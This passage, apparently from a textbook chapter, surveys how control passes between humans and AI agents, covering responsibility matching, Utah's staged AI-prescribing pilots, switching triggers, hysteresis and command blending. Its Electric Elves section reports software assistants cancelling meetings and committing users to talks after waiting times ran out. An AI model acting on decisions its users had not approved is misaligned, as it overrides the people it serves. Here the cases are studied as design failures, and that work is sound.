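In a mixed-initiative scheme, either party may start a change. The operator can catch errors that the robot doesn't recognise, and the robot can alert her to problems she hasn't seen. Methnani and colleagues add that a transfer started by the system is desirable when the human is unresponsive or under extreme stress. But the designer has to build both the displays and the triggers, and the parties can work against each other, for example when the operator hands control back to the robot just as the robot is giving it up.

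A transfer needs someone to receive control, whoever starts it. Methnani and colleagues say that the recipient must be capable, available and authorised, and that a designer should not assume a human will respond to a request. How long a robot can safely wait for an answer therefore limits which schemes are suitable. It can wait for minutes on a wide pavement but not on a tram track.

Who may start a change of control can also depend on its direction. A reasonable scheme for the delivery robot would let the operator take control at any time but return it only when the robot reports that it is ready. The robot could ask to give up control at any time, but could take it from the operator only if the radio link failed. This scheme could correctly be called "mixed initiative", but the term doesn't specify who may start each change or under what conditions.

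The names for such schemes are generally unreliable. Johnson and colleagues quote one definition of adjustable autonomy as operation with "dynamically varying levels of independence, intelligence and control", and note that another author defines sliding autonomy in much the same way. Sheridan's adaptive automation is narrower, because the system itself must decide during operation what to automate and how far. Johnson and colleagues use "adjustable autonomy" for all three, while Methnani and colleagues prefer "variable autonomy". One well-known definition of "mixed initiative" is that each party contributes what it does best, which doesn't specify who may start a change. It is therefore more reliable to compare papers by who can make the change than by the label they use.

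### Matching responsibility to control

When one person does a whole job, she usually has the ability and authority to do it, control over how it goes, and responsibility for the result. Once parts of the job can change hands, one party can have some of these without the others. A common design rule is that the four should match, so nobody should receive authority for something they can't do, and anyone responsible for an outcome should have enough control to affect it.

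Suppose a company holds its operator responsible for every collision during manual control. Robot 14 meets an obstacle, announces a handover and stops steering two seconds later, while the operator is helping robot 3. Eight seconds after that, robot 14 rolls into a parked bicycle. The log lists her as in control for all eight seconds. The handover automatically made her responsible for robot 14, although she hadn't yet looked at the right screen and wasn't actually controlling it.

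Blaming the operator is unfair, and it also hides the fault, because the company may retrain her when it should have changed the handover. It also gives her a good reason to refuse handovers or to steer robots that don't need her, since either improves her chance of avoiding blame. Control without accountability is just as possible. An engineer who changes the navigation software overnight has a great deal of control over what twenty robots do the next day, but may not be answerable to anyone who was on the pavement with them.

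Methnani and colleagues describe a mismatch of this kind in consumer lending. Customers complained that the Apple Card gave men much higher credit limits than their wives, some of whom had better credit scores. Goldman Sachs supplied the lending system. Apple's representatives had no insight into it and could say little more than that an algorithm had decided. Applicants had to wait six months to appeal. New York's financial regulator did not find unlawful discrimination, but it criticised the lack of transparency and the poor response to appeals. Apple had taken on responsibility by launching the card, but its representatives could neither explain nor change a decision.

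The paper uses the case to explain meaningful human control, an idea that began in debates about autonomous weapons. There it meant that humans, not machines, should decide when a weapon may use lethal force and should be responsible for that decision. Having a person present to press a button is not enough, because she may have too little information to choose sensibly or no influence over the parts of the system that matter.

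The paper adopts a philosophical account with two conditions. A system must track the relevant moral reasons, which means its behaviour must respond to the considerations people would want it to respond to. It must also be possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person who understands the system and accepts responsibility. A delivery robot that gives way to a wheelchair user because the user has nowhere else to go meets the tracking condition in that situation, even if no operator is watching. Tracing fails if the company can name the operator on duty but she did not know she was answerable for that robot.

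Methnani and colleagues argue that variable autonomy meets these conditions because designing it requires writing down who may transfer what to whom, and under what circumstances. I agree that it requires this documentation, but I think they expect too much from it. Designers could document a transfer well and still give the person taking over only two seconds to react. An employee who could investigate and reverse decisions would have given Apple's customers much of the help they needed, and a lender could provide one without varying the software's autonomy. Their argument is also conceptual, and they test no system.

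### The case against choosing a level

All the schemes so far treat the problem as one of allocation, in which somebody decides how much freedom the agent gets and then adjusts it. Johnson and colleagues, including Bradshaw himself, think this leaves out the most important part, interdependence, which is how each party's work depends on the other's. In what they call coactive design, the designer starts from interdependence and builds the agent's abilities around it.

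They add a third dimension, support for interdependence, to self-sufficiency and self-directedness. It covers how well an agent supports others who depend on it and how well it copes with its own dependence on them. A robot can be highly capable and have wide permissions yet do badly on both because it neither reports its progress nor accepts advice. In their view, the operator and the robot need complementary abilities. If the operator needs to know the robot's status, the robot must be able to report it, and if she can help it navigate, its navigation software must accept outside guidance.

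Some dependencies are hard, meaning that the work cannot proceed without the thing it depends on. A robot entering a room has a hard dependency on the door if there is only one, and a soft dependency on each door if there are two. Soft dependencies also include information that isn't required but could change what somebody does, such as "I'm running late" or "it has started to rain". Somebody has to monitor each dependency, either by watching or by waiting for a signal.

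When the robot is stuck behind the van, a designer thinking in levels would ask whether the operator or the agent should steer, while a coactive designer would ask what each of them lacks. The operator may know from a phone call that the van will leave in a minute, and the robot may have measured that the gap on the left is four centimetres too narrow. Either fact would be enough to decide what to do without transferring control, if the system can pass it on.

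The paper offers little evidence. In a pilot study, twelve people in teams of various sizes searched nine virtual rooms for coloured blocks and delivered them in a set order. Players could see only the room they were in. Typically, around 60 percent of what they said was updates on progress and block locations, and this share grew as the ordering became more complex. So people talk a lot about soft dependencies even in a simple task. But the teams included no software agents, and the study did not compare a coactive design with any other, so it does not show how much an agent built this way would improve the work.

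There are also good arguments for using levels. Miller and Parasuraman recommend applying a scale to each subtask, since a single level for a whole job is an average across its subtasks. Levels applied this way no longer hide the differences between steering, route planning and asking for help. They are easy to learn and test. Five functions that can each be manual or automatic allow 32 arrangements, and an operator under pressure is much more likely to remember which of three named modes she is in than which of those 32 arrangements is active. A regulator can also write "a human approves every decision" into an agreement more easily than a map of soft dependencies.

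Coactive design doesn't remove the need for arbitration either. When the robot reports the narrow gap and the operator disagrees, something still has to determine whose command controls the wheels. The two approaches fit together reasonably well if the designer uses interdependence to decide what the parties must be able to tell each other, and a few levels to state who may act. Johnson and colleagues intend their method for sophisticated roles such as caretaker or co-worker, and say it is not for systems that still lack reliable basic autonomy.

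### A planned schedule: AI prescribing in Utah

Permissions can also change over months according to a plan. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, October 2026) reported that the state had approved an AI from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. Adults can get only topical treatments, and the system doesn't cover severe acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the software uses facial images and structured clinical data to choose among preapproved treatment pathways.

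In the first stage, limited to 100 patients, a licensed physician approves each prescription before it goes to the patient. In the second, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself, and each day a physician reviews those it has issued. In the third, a physician reviews a sample each week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

The three stages change what the AI is permitted to do but not its ability, since the same software could pick the same cream in all of them. The physician's powers change much more. In the first stage, no prescription takes effect without her agreement. Under daily review, the AI's decision takes effect and she can only correct it, perhaps after the patient has begun using the cream. Under sampling, no physician sees most of the prescriptions. The term "physician oversight" describes every stage, but the physician controls each prescription only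 in the first.

Responsibility has to move with authority, and the state has placed it with the company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring and operating the service, and bars its terms of use from disclaiming liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs. This is a better match than holding a physician answerable for prescriptions she never saw. The authority itself is less secure, because a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones, as Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out. She also asks whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

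Two other Utah pilots, both for renewing prescriptions, use different schedules. Legion's pilot handles psychiatric medication (Utah Department of Commerce), and Doctronic's covers nearly 200 common medicines (Mondaq, *The chatbot will see you now*).

| Pilot | Checked before release | Checked afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nolla Health | Every prescription for 100 patients | Daily review across 500 patients, then a weekly sample |
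| Doctronic | First 250 renewals in each drug class | About 10 percent, at random |
| Legion | First 250 requests, with over 98 percent agreement | Next 1,000, with over 99 percent agreement, then monthly random samples |

Doctronic's schedule counts each drug class separately, which follows Bradshaw's advice to judge autonomy by task. A good record with asthma inhalers is weak evidence of how the system will perform with blood-pressure tablets. Legion's schedule sets a standard of performance as well as a number of cases. The system passes the first stage only if it differs from the physician in at most four of 250 requests. A system that truly agreed with the physician only 97 percent of the time would still pass by luck about one time in eight. A hundred cases can establish less, because even if physicians corrected none of 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be 3 percent.

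Nolla has said that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its system's recommendations in real cases. A system with that agreement rate would usually fail Legion's first test. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because two dermatologists may reasonably choose different creams for the same patient, while a renewal is closer to a yes-or-no decision. A threshold for acne would be more informative if someone first measured how often physicians agree with each other.

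### What should reverse the schedule

The system can return a single case to a human, or all cases can go back to human control. Legion's system must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks. Other patients' renewals continue as before. Reversing the schedule means a physician again approves every prescription, including those that look routine.

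A fall in agreement below the rate that justified the current stage is an obvious reason for a reversal. But each stage produces less evidence than the one before. Suppose the AI issues 200 prescriptions a week, a physician samples 20 of them, and a new fault makes four of the 200 wrong. Her sample has about a one in three chance of including any of the four. She would typically need a few weeks to see the first error, and by then a dozen patients might have the wrong treatment. Waiting for enough errors to prove a decline statistically would take far longer, so a reversal should require much less evidence than an advance did.

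An update to the software should send it back at least one stage, even if it has made no errors, because its record comes from the earlier version. A new group of patients or a new medicine should do the same, at least for those cases. A single serious injury should suspend the service until somebody understands the cause. The designer should also watch the reviewers, since a physician who has agreed with 400 prescriptions in a row may have stopped reading them.

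Somebody must have the authority to order the reversal, and Utah has already had a dispute over this. On 20 April 2026 the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. In its letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members signed, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), which thanked them and answered their objections the next day. The board had medical expertise but was only making a recommendation, and by October the state was expanding the programme with three new pilots that could eventually operate without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

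Nolla worked with the medical board before launching, which is an improvement, but consultation doesn't give the board a veto. Nolla's agreement allows changes to the safety protocol when all the parties sign them. This requirement makes sense for loosening oversight or adding a treatment, but it works poorly in an emergency. A reviewing physician who sees three bad reactions in a morning should be able to halt new prescriptions immediately and get the signatures later.

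Reversal also requires enough physicians. If a service grew from 100 patients to 10,000 under weekly sampling, returning to its first stage would take roughly a hundred times as much physician time as that stage originally did. If the company hasn't kept those physicians available, it can reverse only by letting patients wait or by no longer accepting them. The plan should specify which. Before each expansion, the company should know how many prescriptions its physicians could approve by hand the next day.

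## Switching control between human and agent

The simplest way to arbitrate is to let one party decide at a time. Utah's permissions change over months, but a robot at a kerb may need to hand over a single decision and regain control within seconds. A rule for this must specify when to hand over, how long to wait, and what to do if no answer comes.

### The Electric Elves

A research group at the University of Southern California discovered how much the waiting matters when it built the Electric Elves, a set of software assistants for its own members. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) describes the project. Each member had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for research talks and order lunch. Friday contacted its user through a dialog box on the office computer, a mobile phone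 or a handheld organiser, sometimes fitted with a GPS receiver.

Friday's most common and most difficult decision was whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user generally knew, while Friday had to estimate this from the user's location. Friday could ask, but constant questions are a nuisance, and a user who is driving may not answer while colleagues are waiting.

The first version learned two decision trees, which are sequences of simple tests, from its user's past answers. One tree chose an action and the other chose whether to ask first. When Friday asked, it waited indefinitely, even with people already in the room. The researchers therefore added a time limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided by itself. They then ran the system around the clock, and it made some memorable mistakes:

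- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from a few examples.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- Another Friday postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give, again after a time-out.

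Friday asked for human input when its judgement was poor, and five minutes without a reply didn't improve that judgement. The time limit also didn't depend on the stakes, although a cancelled meeting with a director is much harder to repair than a postponed one. And because Friday considered each short delay separately, it never accounted for the total annoyance of all 50.

### Asking, waiting and taking the decision back

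Scerri and colleagues replaced the single transfer with a "transfer-of-control strategy", a planned sequence of moves that ends when whoever has control makes the decision. A move can give someone the decision, with or without a time limit, or gain time by changing an arrangement with other people. They write H for the human, A for the agent and D for a move that gains time.

| Strategy | Friday | A delivery robot facing an obstacle |
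|---|---|---|
| A | Decides at once | Picks a way round by itself |
| H | Asks and waits indefinitely | Stops until the operator answers |
| H(5)A | Asks, waits five minutes, then decides | Asks, waits for a set time, then picks a way round |
| HDHA | Asks, postpones the meeting, asks again, then decides | Asks, backs out of people's way, asks again, then decides |

To compare strategies, the designer needs to estimate how good each party's decision will be, how soon a reply will come, how the harm from waiting grows, and how much harm comes from gaining more time. The estimate of decision quality includes the damage from a wrong decision, so an agent that is right nine times out of ten can still score badly if its one error is to wrongly cancel the director's meeting.

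For the strategy "ask, wait until time T, then decide", the expected utility (the average value over everything that might happen) is

EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) [Q_H − W(t)] dt + P(no reply by T) × [Q_A − W(T)]

Here p(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, Q_H and Q_A are the values of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W(t) is the penalty for having waited t. The integral covers cases where the human answers in time. The last term covers cases where the human does not, so the agent incurs the penalty for the whole wait and still has to decide by itself. The full model also lets the quality of either party's decision change over time.

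### How long should the robot wait?

Suppose a delivery robot stops at a half-blocked pavement. The operator's decision is worth 10 points and the robot's own is worth 6. The operator's reply time is exponentially distributed with a mean of 20 seconds, so the chance of a reply in the next second stays at about one in twenty however long the robot has already waited. Waiting t seconds subtracts 0.005t² points, because the robot is in people's way and they become less patient. That is half a point after 10 seconds, 2 after 20 and 8 after 40.

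If the robot decides at once, it gets 6 points. If it waits indefinitely, it gets 10 points minus the average penalty for waiting. For an exponential delay with a mean of 20, the average of t² is 2 × 20², or 800, so the average penalty is 4 points, which leaves 6. On these figures, asking seems to have no advantage over deciding at once.

A deadline can limit how long a robot waits for an answer. If waiting t seconds carries a penalty of 0.005t² points, then after t seconds, one more second adds about 0.01t points to the penalty. That second also gives the robot a 0.05 chance of gaining 4 points, an expected gain of 0.2 points. The robot should therefore keep waiting until 0.01t reaches 0.2, at 20 seconds.

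With these numbers, the formula above simplifies to EU(T) = 6 + 4(T/20)e^(−T/20). At T = 20 this is 6 + 4/e, or about 7.5 points. The operator answers within the deadline about 63 percent of the time. Otherwise the robot decides alone and ends up with 4 points, but it avoids the very long waits that made the indefinite strategy lose so many points.

More generally, if replies take τ seconds on average and waiting costs ct², the best deadline is (Q_H − Q_A) / (2cτ).

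| Average reply time | Cost of waiting t seconds | Best deadline | Value with that deadline | Value of waiting indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 0.005t² | 20 s | 7.5 | 6 |
| 10 s | 0.005t² | 40 s | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 40 s | 0.005t² | 10 s | 6.5 | −6 |
| 20 s | 0.01t² | 10 s | 6.9 | 2 |
| 20 s | 0.0025t² | 40 s | 8.3 | 8 |

A slower operator should get a shorter deadline, because each second spent waiting for her is less likely to bring an answer. Many designers would instead give her more time out of courtesy. With a fast operator, the deadline hardly affects the average, but it still helps when she is away from her desk. The robot should also wait less if its own decisions are better. If its decision were worth 9 points, the best deadline would be 5 seconds.

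The robot has a deadline because the penalty for each second of waiting is larger than the last. If the penalty were a flat 0.1 points per second, the robot would always gain more from waiting another second (0.2 points) than it would lose, so it should wait indefinitely. At a flat 0.3 points, it shouldn't ask at all. Scerri and colleagues derive the general result that if the penalty doesn't accelerate and the chance of a reply stays constant, an agent that was right to hand over a decision has no reason to take it back. In practice the chance of a reply probably falls, since an operator who has been silent for a minute may not have seen the request. The best deadline is then earlier than the formula gives, and a designer can use logged reply times to check how much earlier.

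The robot could also gain time. Suppose that after 20 seconds it can reverse into a driveway, which loses 0.5 points but resets the penalty for waiting to zero. A fresh 20-second wait is worth about 1.5 points more than deciding immediately, so the move is worthwhile, and the whole strategy is now worth about 7.8 points. Extra time helps most when replies are neither very fast nor very slow, because it is no use if the operator answers immediately or never answers. Scerri and colleagues also prove that no fixed number of such moves is best in every case, because the best number depends on how quickly the penalty grows with each further delay.

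### From the formula to a working system

The formula fixes a plan in advance, but Friday's users moved around. They took about five minutes on average to answer a dialog box in the office and about an hour on the handheld organiser, so the best strategy changed when somebody left her desk. Scerri and colleagues therefore used a Markov decision process, a model that lists the situations an agent can be in, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what happens next, and a reward for each step. Value iteration, a standard algorithm, repeatedly improves its estimate of the total reward to expect from each situation until it has found the best action for each.

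For a meeting, the situation included the time, the user's location, who had control, whether the user had replied and how often Friday had already postponed. Together these gave 2,800 possible situations for each meeting. Friday could ask, wait, postpone, cancel, or announce that the user would or wouldn't attend. It lost reward for keeping people waiting, for postponing, and for sending messages, with a larger penalty for phone messages than for a dialog box. The model effectively ruled out a fourth postponement. Users could also add absolute rules, and some forbade their agents to move meetings into the lunch hour.

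The researchers' estimates show why one strategy could not serve every meeting:

| Meeting and user's location | Decide alone | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, active participant in the office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, active participant away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, passive participant away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 |

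Asking and waiting indefinitely scored −277 in the first case and many millions below zero in the other two. Those losses come from assuming that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so the ranking of the strategies is more believable than the exact scores.

The researchers also varied the penalty for postponing a meeting and counted the situations in which Friday would ask the user. It asked in the most situations when the penalty was medium. When the penalty was low, a mistake did little harm and Friday could decide alone, and when it was very high, Friday could confidently leave the meeting time unchanged.

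About ten people used the new version heavily from June to December 2000. It monitored nearly 700 meetings, and for most users about half of these were delayed. The agents usually initiated at least half of the delays, and people initiated the rest. The group also let the agents run auctions to decide who would give its research talks. The agents chose the speaker in five of seven auctions, and a person stepped in for the other two because of unusual circumstances, such as a visitor.

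None of the four mistakes happened again, and most of the remaining errors were questions asked a few minutes too early. Some users complained about privacy because the system posted their locations on a web page, and some began arriving early because they feared their agent would decide they were late and postpone the meeting. The users belonged to the group that built the system, and nobody ran the two versions side by side, so the results don't establish how much time the system saved. But they give good reason to think that accounting for the harm caused by waiting and by errors prevents such mistakes, because the new model addressed the cause of each mistake.

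A designer may not need a Markov decision process to get this benefit. The talk auctions were much alike from week to week, so the researchers replaced the full model with three lines of code that asked the team leader, waited, and then decided. In replays of three logged auctions, the full model closed the auctions with 25, 14 and 29 percent of the available time left, and the three-line version with 26, 20 and 23 percent. The full model is worth using when reply times or stakes vary a lot. In simulations with random teams, the best strategy transferred control more than once in 70 percent of cases.

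### Switching while working side by side

Salikutluk and colleagues (2024), in *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace*, tested an agent that changed its autonomy while a person worked next to it, whereas the people Friday dealt with were mostly elsewhere. In a computer game set in an office, the person and a robot unpacked boxes of documents, books and rubbish. Only the person could pick up documents and only the robot could fetch the labels for them, so neither could finish alone. A completed folder or a shelved book earned 5 points, and binned rubbish earned 1. New boxes came only if somebody answered the doorbell in time, and the person could easily miss the doorbell because she could not see behind her.

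The robot had four levels of autonomy, which differed in what the robot did when its current job became impossible or something more important came up.

- With no autonomy, it stood idle or carried on until the person gave a command.
- With low autonomy, it asked what to do.
- With moderate autonomy, it suggested an action and waited for confirmation.
- With high autonomy, it acted and informed the person. If it wanted the person to change what she was doing, it could still only suggest this.

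A fifth version moved between these levels according to fixed rules, which the researchers based on earlier literature and a pilot study. If the robot was confident which colour of label the person needed, it brought one. If it was less sure, it suggested a colour, and if it was unsure, it asked. It switched from the rubbish to sorting books without asking. It could answer the door, or ask the person to do so when she was better placed. If she gave a command that seemed inefficient, the robot could propose an alternative once, but then had to obey.

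Fifty people took part, ten with each version, and each played three rounds of eight minutes.

| Autonomy | Mean score (standard deviation) | Mean number of commands | Rated intelligence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 206.0 (34.6) | 30 | 2.1 |
| Low | 197.4 (30.9) | 31 | 2.1 |
| Moderate | 203.3 (30.6) | 19 | 2.6 |
| High | 210.9 (36.8) | 16 | 2.6 |
| Adaptive | 220.0 (36.0) | 17.5 | 3.6 |

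The adaptive version had the highest average score, but none of the differences in total score were statistically significant. It led the high-autonomy version by about 9 points, a quarter of a standard deviation, and a study with ten people per group has little chance of detecting a difference that small. The paper's statement that performance was "best" with the adaptive agent is therefore true only of the averages.

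Teams with the high-autonomy or adaptive agent accepted significantly more deliveries than the others, which was the clearest difference in the work itself. Both agents could answer the doorbell without permission, so this result shows the value of letting the agent do that, but not that reducing its autonomy elsewhere helped. Teams with the high-autonomy agent even completed slightly more folders, 17.0 against 16.6, though the agent sometimes brought the wrong label.

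Participants responded to only 27 percent of the low-autonomy robot's questions, and several said they had missed its messages because they were busy. They accepted about 66 percent of the moderate robot's suggestions and 42 percent of the adaptive robot's. Many disliked suggestions that they change their own work, including one participant whom the robot asked to answer the door when she was already on her way. An agent that hands a decision to a busy person may get no reply, even if the person is nearby, so it needs a plan for that case.

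The game cannot show what happens when switching errors have serious consequences. Apart from missing the doorbell, neither party could make a serious mistake. A person who received a blue label instead of a green one could use it on another document or throw it away. The robot knew the position of every object, and each person played for less than half an hour, so the study provides little evidence about bad sensors or about people who stop checking after a month. Some participants were reluctant to reply because they had to move from the keyboard to the mouse. Salikutluk and colleagues suggest testing adaptation in settings with larger errors, where they expect it to matter more.

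### What should trigger a switch

The office robot relied on its confidence, the most common trigger in the literature. *Human-Robot Interaction via a Joint-Initiative Supervised Autonomy (JISA) Framework* (Sidaoui, Daher and Asmar, 2021) gives a procedure for building such a trigger. The designer runs the system without human help, notes where it fails, and looks for a measurable warning. This can be an event, such as losing sensor data or failing to find a route, or a number that crosses a threshold, such as the spread of a robot's estimates of its own position. The designer also specifies what the robot does if nobody replies to each request. It might ask again, treat silence as approval or refusal after a fixed time, or do another task in the meantime.

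A confidence trigger still misses errors that the robot doesn't recognise, such as its laser sensor failing to detect a transparent obstacle, so Sidaoui and colleagues also let the supervisor step in unasked. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), a method for robots that learn from human corrections, tries to reduce the problem with two triggers. The robot hands over control if its situation is unfamiliar, or if the situation is familiar but its learned estimate of its chance of success is low. It uses the estimate only in familiar situations because it has no experience of unfamiliar ones to base it on.

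When people choose when to take over, they mostly react to the state of the task. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks while it learned, and they tended to step in when its progress stalled. Their action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 percent of corrections. A stall may be a good reason to call for help, but a designer who assumes that a human takeover always helps will set the threshold for handing over control too low.

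Still, a human and a model together can do much better than either alone. In the user study in *SAPS* (2026), 13 people used a real robot arm with a pretrained AI model. The model alone succeeded in 8.3 percent of attempts, and people steering throughout succeeded in 34.5 percent. With a takeover scheme, the success rate was 77.4 percent, and people were in control 44 percent of the time. Although the model usually failed alone, it was perhaps good at the parts that people found hard to steer.

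The operator's workload can also trigger a switch, since she may need relief even when the agent is performing no better than before. In *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026) built a flight simulator to study this, in which an AI recommends taking over altitude and heading and the pilot accepts or refuses. In a pilot study, average performance was 64 percent without help, 81 percent with an autopilot that pilots switched on themselves, and 89 percent with the AI's recommendations. Reported workload across the same three conditions fell from 14.4 to 13.4 to 12.6 out of 20.

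These figures are weak evidence for better timing. Paul and colleagues don't give the number of participants or any significance tests. Everyone flew the conditions in the same order, with the AI last in each of two rounds, so practice could explain part of the gain. The AI could also fly the aircraft to its next goal, which the simpler autopilot could not.

Workload triggers can make the operator's load swing up and down if the agent takes over tasks when she is overloaded and returns them when she is free. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) cites earlier findings that such swings can cause stress and fatigue, so it compares its adaptive policy with policies that keep the load constant.

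A program can learn from recorded data when to help a person, but how well it does depends on which signals it receives. Singh, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation*, developed a way to choose those signals from logs, without repeated trials on people. They first tried it on a simulated moon lander. With the normal readings of position, speed and angle, the learned controller scored 231. It scored 94 when they added two random signals and −15 when they removed position. They then applied the method to a NASA task battery in which a person tracks a target, watches gauges, balances fuel tanks and answers the radio. An unreliable heart-rate sensor could similarly degrade a program that decides when an operator needs relief.

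### Switching back and forth

Suppose a robot hands control to its operator whenever its confidence is below 0.70 and takes it back whenever its confidence is above 0.70. If its confidence fluctuates between 0.69 and 0.71, control can switch several times a second, leaving the operator too little time to do anything useful.

*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) defines the burden on a supervisor as B = L × C + D, where C is the number of switches, L is the time each switch takes, and D is the time the supervisor spends acting. Both times are measured in units of one action. Control switches at the start and end of each intervention, so ten interventions of two actions each give a burden of 20L + 20, while two interventions of ten actions each give 4L + 20. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the burdens are 120 and 40, although the supervisor takes 20 actions in both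 cases.

LazyDAgger uses separate thresholds for handing control to the human and returning it to the robot. Engineers call this hysteresis, and it also keeps a room thermostat from repeatedly clicking on and off. The robot in the example could ask for help below 0.60 and resume only above 0.80, so small fluctuations around 0.70 would have no effect. LazyDAgger bases its switches on the difference between the robot's action and the human's. When the robot is in control, it has to predict this difference. Once the human is acting, the program compares her action with the one the robot would have taken and returns control only when the two are very close.

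Hoque and colleagues tested this on a robot that smoothed, aligned and folded a piece of fabric, with ten attempts for each method.

| Method | Successes | Switches | Human actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 0 of 10 | None | None |
| One threshold | 2 of 10 | 53 | 34 |
| Separate thresholds | 8 of 10 | 21 | 43 |

With one threshold, control returned to the robot too early, often before the person had got it past the difficult part, and five attempts ran out of moves. Separate thresholds required more human actions but far fewer interruptions. By the formula, they reduce the burden whenever a switch takes longer than about 0.28 of an action. Both of the remaining failures happened because the robot didn't ask for help when it should have, which hysteresis can't correct.

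Another remedy is to require several consistent readings in a row before switching control. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) does this for two-armed robots handling things like towels and tote bags. It compares the camera images and the robot's planned movements with a memory of successful runs. While the robot is in control, it searches only near the current stage of the task, because similar-looking moments at other stages may call for different movements. While the person is in control, it searches the whole memory, because the person may have advanced the task. Control passes to the person only after a set number of consecutive bad readings, and returns to the robot only after a set number of consecutive good ones.

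Tang and Zhi set each direction's threshold from the scores of successful demonstrations held out of training, so nobody has to guess a cutoff. Across nine real tasks, they report higher success and less operator time than when people decided when to step in. They measured success after retraining the robot on the corrections, so the gain may come as much from better training examples as from better timing. Because the memory contains only successful runs, a sound but unusual movement looks like a mistake.

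An even simpler method is to set a minimum duration for each human takeover. *AURA* (2026), a study of robots driving through city streets, replayed 29 recorded scenarios, assuming that each takeover lasted one, two or three seconds instead of a fifth of a second. Longer holds reduced the number of takeovers, because one takeover replaced several that would have followed, but they increased the time under human control.

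All these remedies make the system slower to react. If a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second needs five bad readings half a second apart before it reacts, it travels more than three metres after the first bad reading. The delays should therefore apply mainly to returning control to the agent. A person's stop command and an automatic stop for an obstacle should both take effect at once.

Fewer switches are not always better. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) calculated the best moments to switch control during a simulated drone's descent, with a penalty for each switch. A second program stood in for the human, correcting errors faster but incurring a higher penalty.

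| Rule | Total cost | Average switches |
|---|---|---|
| Agent throughout | 45.6 | 0 |
| Human throughout | 43.2 | 0 |
| Human takes over when the error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 |
| Calculated switching | 40.5 | 1.8 |

Switching at a single error threshold did worse than not switching at all. The timing of the switches is a likelier explanation than the unnecessary transitions Banik and Hovakimyan suggest, since this rule switched only half as often as the best one. It called in the human when the drone was far from its target, and their model penalizes a switch more the greater that distance is.

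The calculation also allows for a person who may not act. If a takeover carries a penalty h and the person steps in with probability p, relying on her is worthwhile only when her control would save more than h/p. With a penalty of 0.3, the saving must exceed 0.43 if she steps in 70 percent of the time, and 1.0 if she does so 30 percent of the time. The penalty and savings all scale with the squared distance from the target. No one has tested these figures with real operators.

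The transfer itself also needs care, even when the rule has chosen the right moment for it. *I3L* (2026), a system for robots that move around and handle objects, discards the robot's planned movements when a person takes over or lets go, because those movements no longer fit the situation. After the person lets go, their control continues for a short delay, and then the robot holds still until it has made a new plan. When a person takes over, the command changes gradually from the robot's to the person's over two seconds. Both influence the motors during that time, so even a scheme that trades control can include a short period of sharing it.

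## Blending human and agent commands

In a blending scheme, the person's and the agent's commands both influence the motors throughout the work, not only during a handover. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give the most common rule, a weighted average:

command = α × agent's command + (1 − α) × human's command

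The arbitration weight α is a number from 0 to 1. At 0 the human has full control, and at 1 the agent does. If α is 0.25 and the operator of a delivery robot steers 10 degrees left while the agent steers 30 degrees left, the robot turns 15 degrees left. The commands can be speeds, forces or positions, as long as the human and the agent both give the same kind. Switching is a special case in which α is always either 0 or 1, as *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) points out.

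Blending was more common than trading control in the 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 that Hagenow and colleagues surveyed. Of these, 32 blended the human's and agent's inputs, 12 traded control between them, and 41 used some form of optimisation, though a paper could count in several categories. In 111 papers, the main benefit to the person was better input, not less work or time. For example, someone steering with a coarse joystick or a brain interface may know exactly where she wants to go but be unable to steer there precisely.

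Some commands cannot be usefully averaged. A half-open gripper may drop a cup, so *SAPS*, which combines a person's steering with a pretrained robot model, does not blend gripper commands. The person can open or close the gripper at any time, and on the real arm the model cannot reverse that choice for five seconds.

### From a joystick movement to a steering angle

A blending program repeats the same steps many times a second (20 in the simulated version of SAPS).

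1. Read the human's input.
2. Infer the goal.
3. Plan the agent's own command towards that goal.
4. Set α.
5. Combine the two commands.
6. Send the result to the motors.

Suppose an operator is driving a robot towards a building with two doors, the first 30 degrees to the left and the second 30 degrees to the right. She steers 10 degrees left. Before this, either door was equally likely. The designer has estimated from old logs that an operator makes such a movement with probability 0.6 if she wants the first door, and 0.2 if she wants the second and is only avoiding a puddle. Bayes' rule gives

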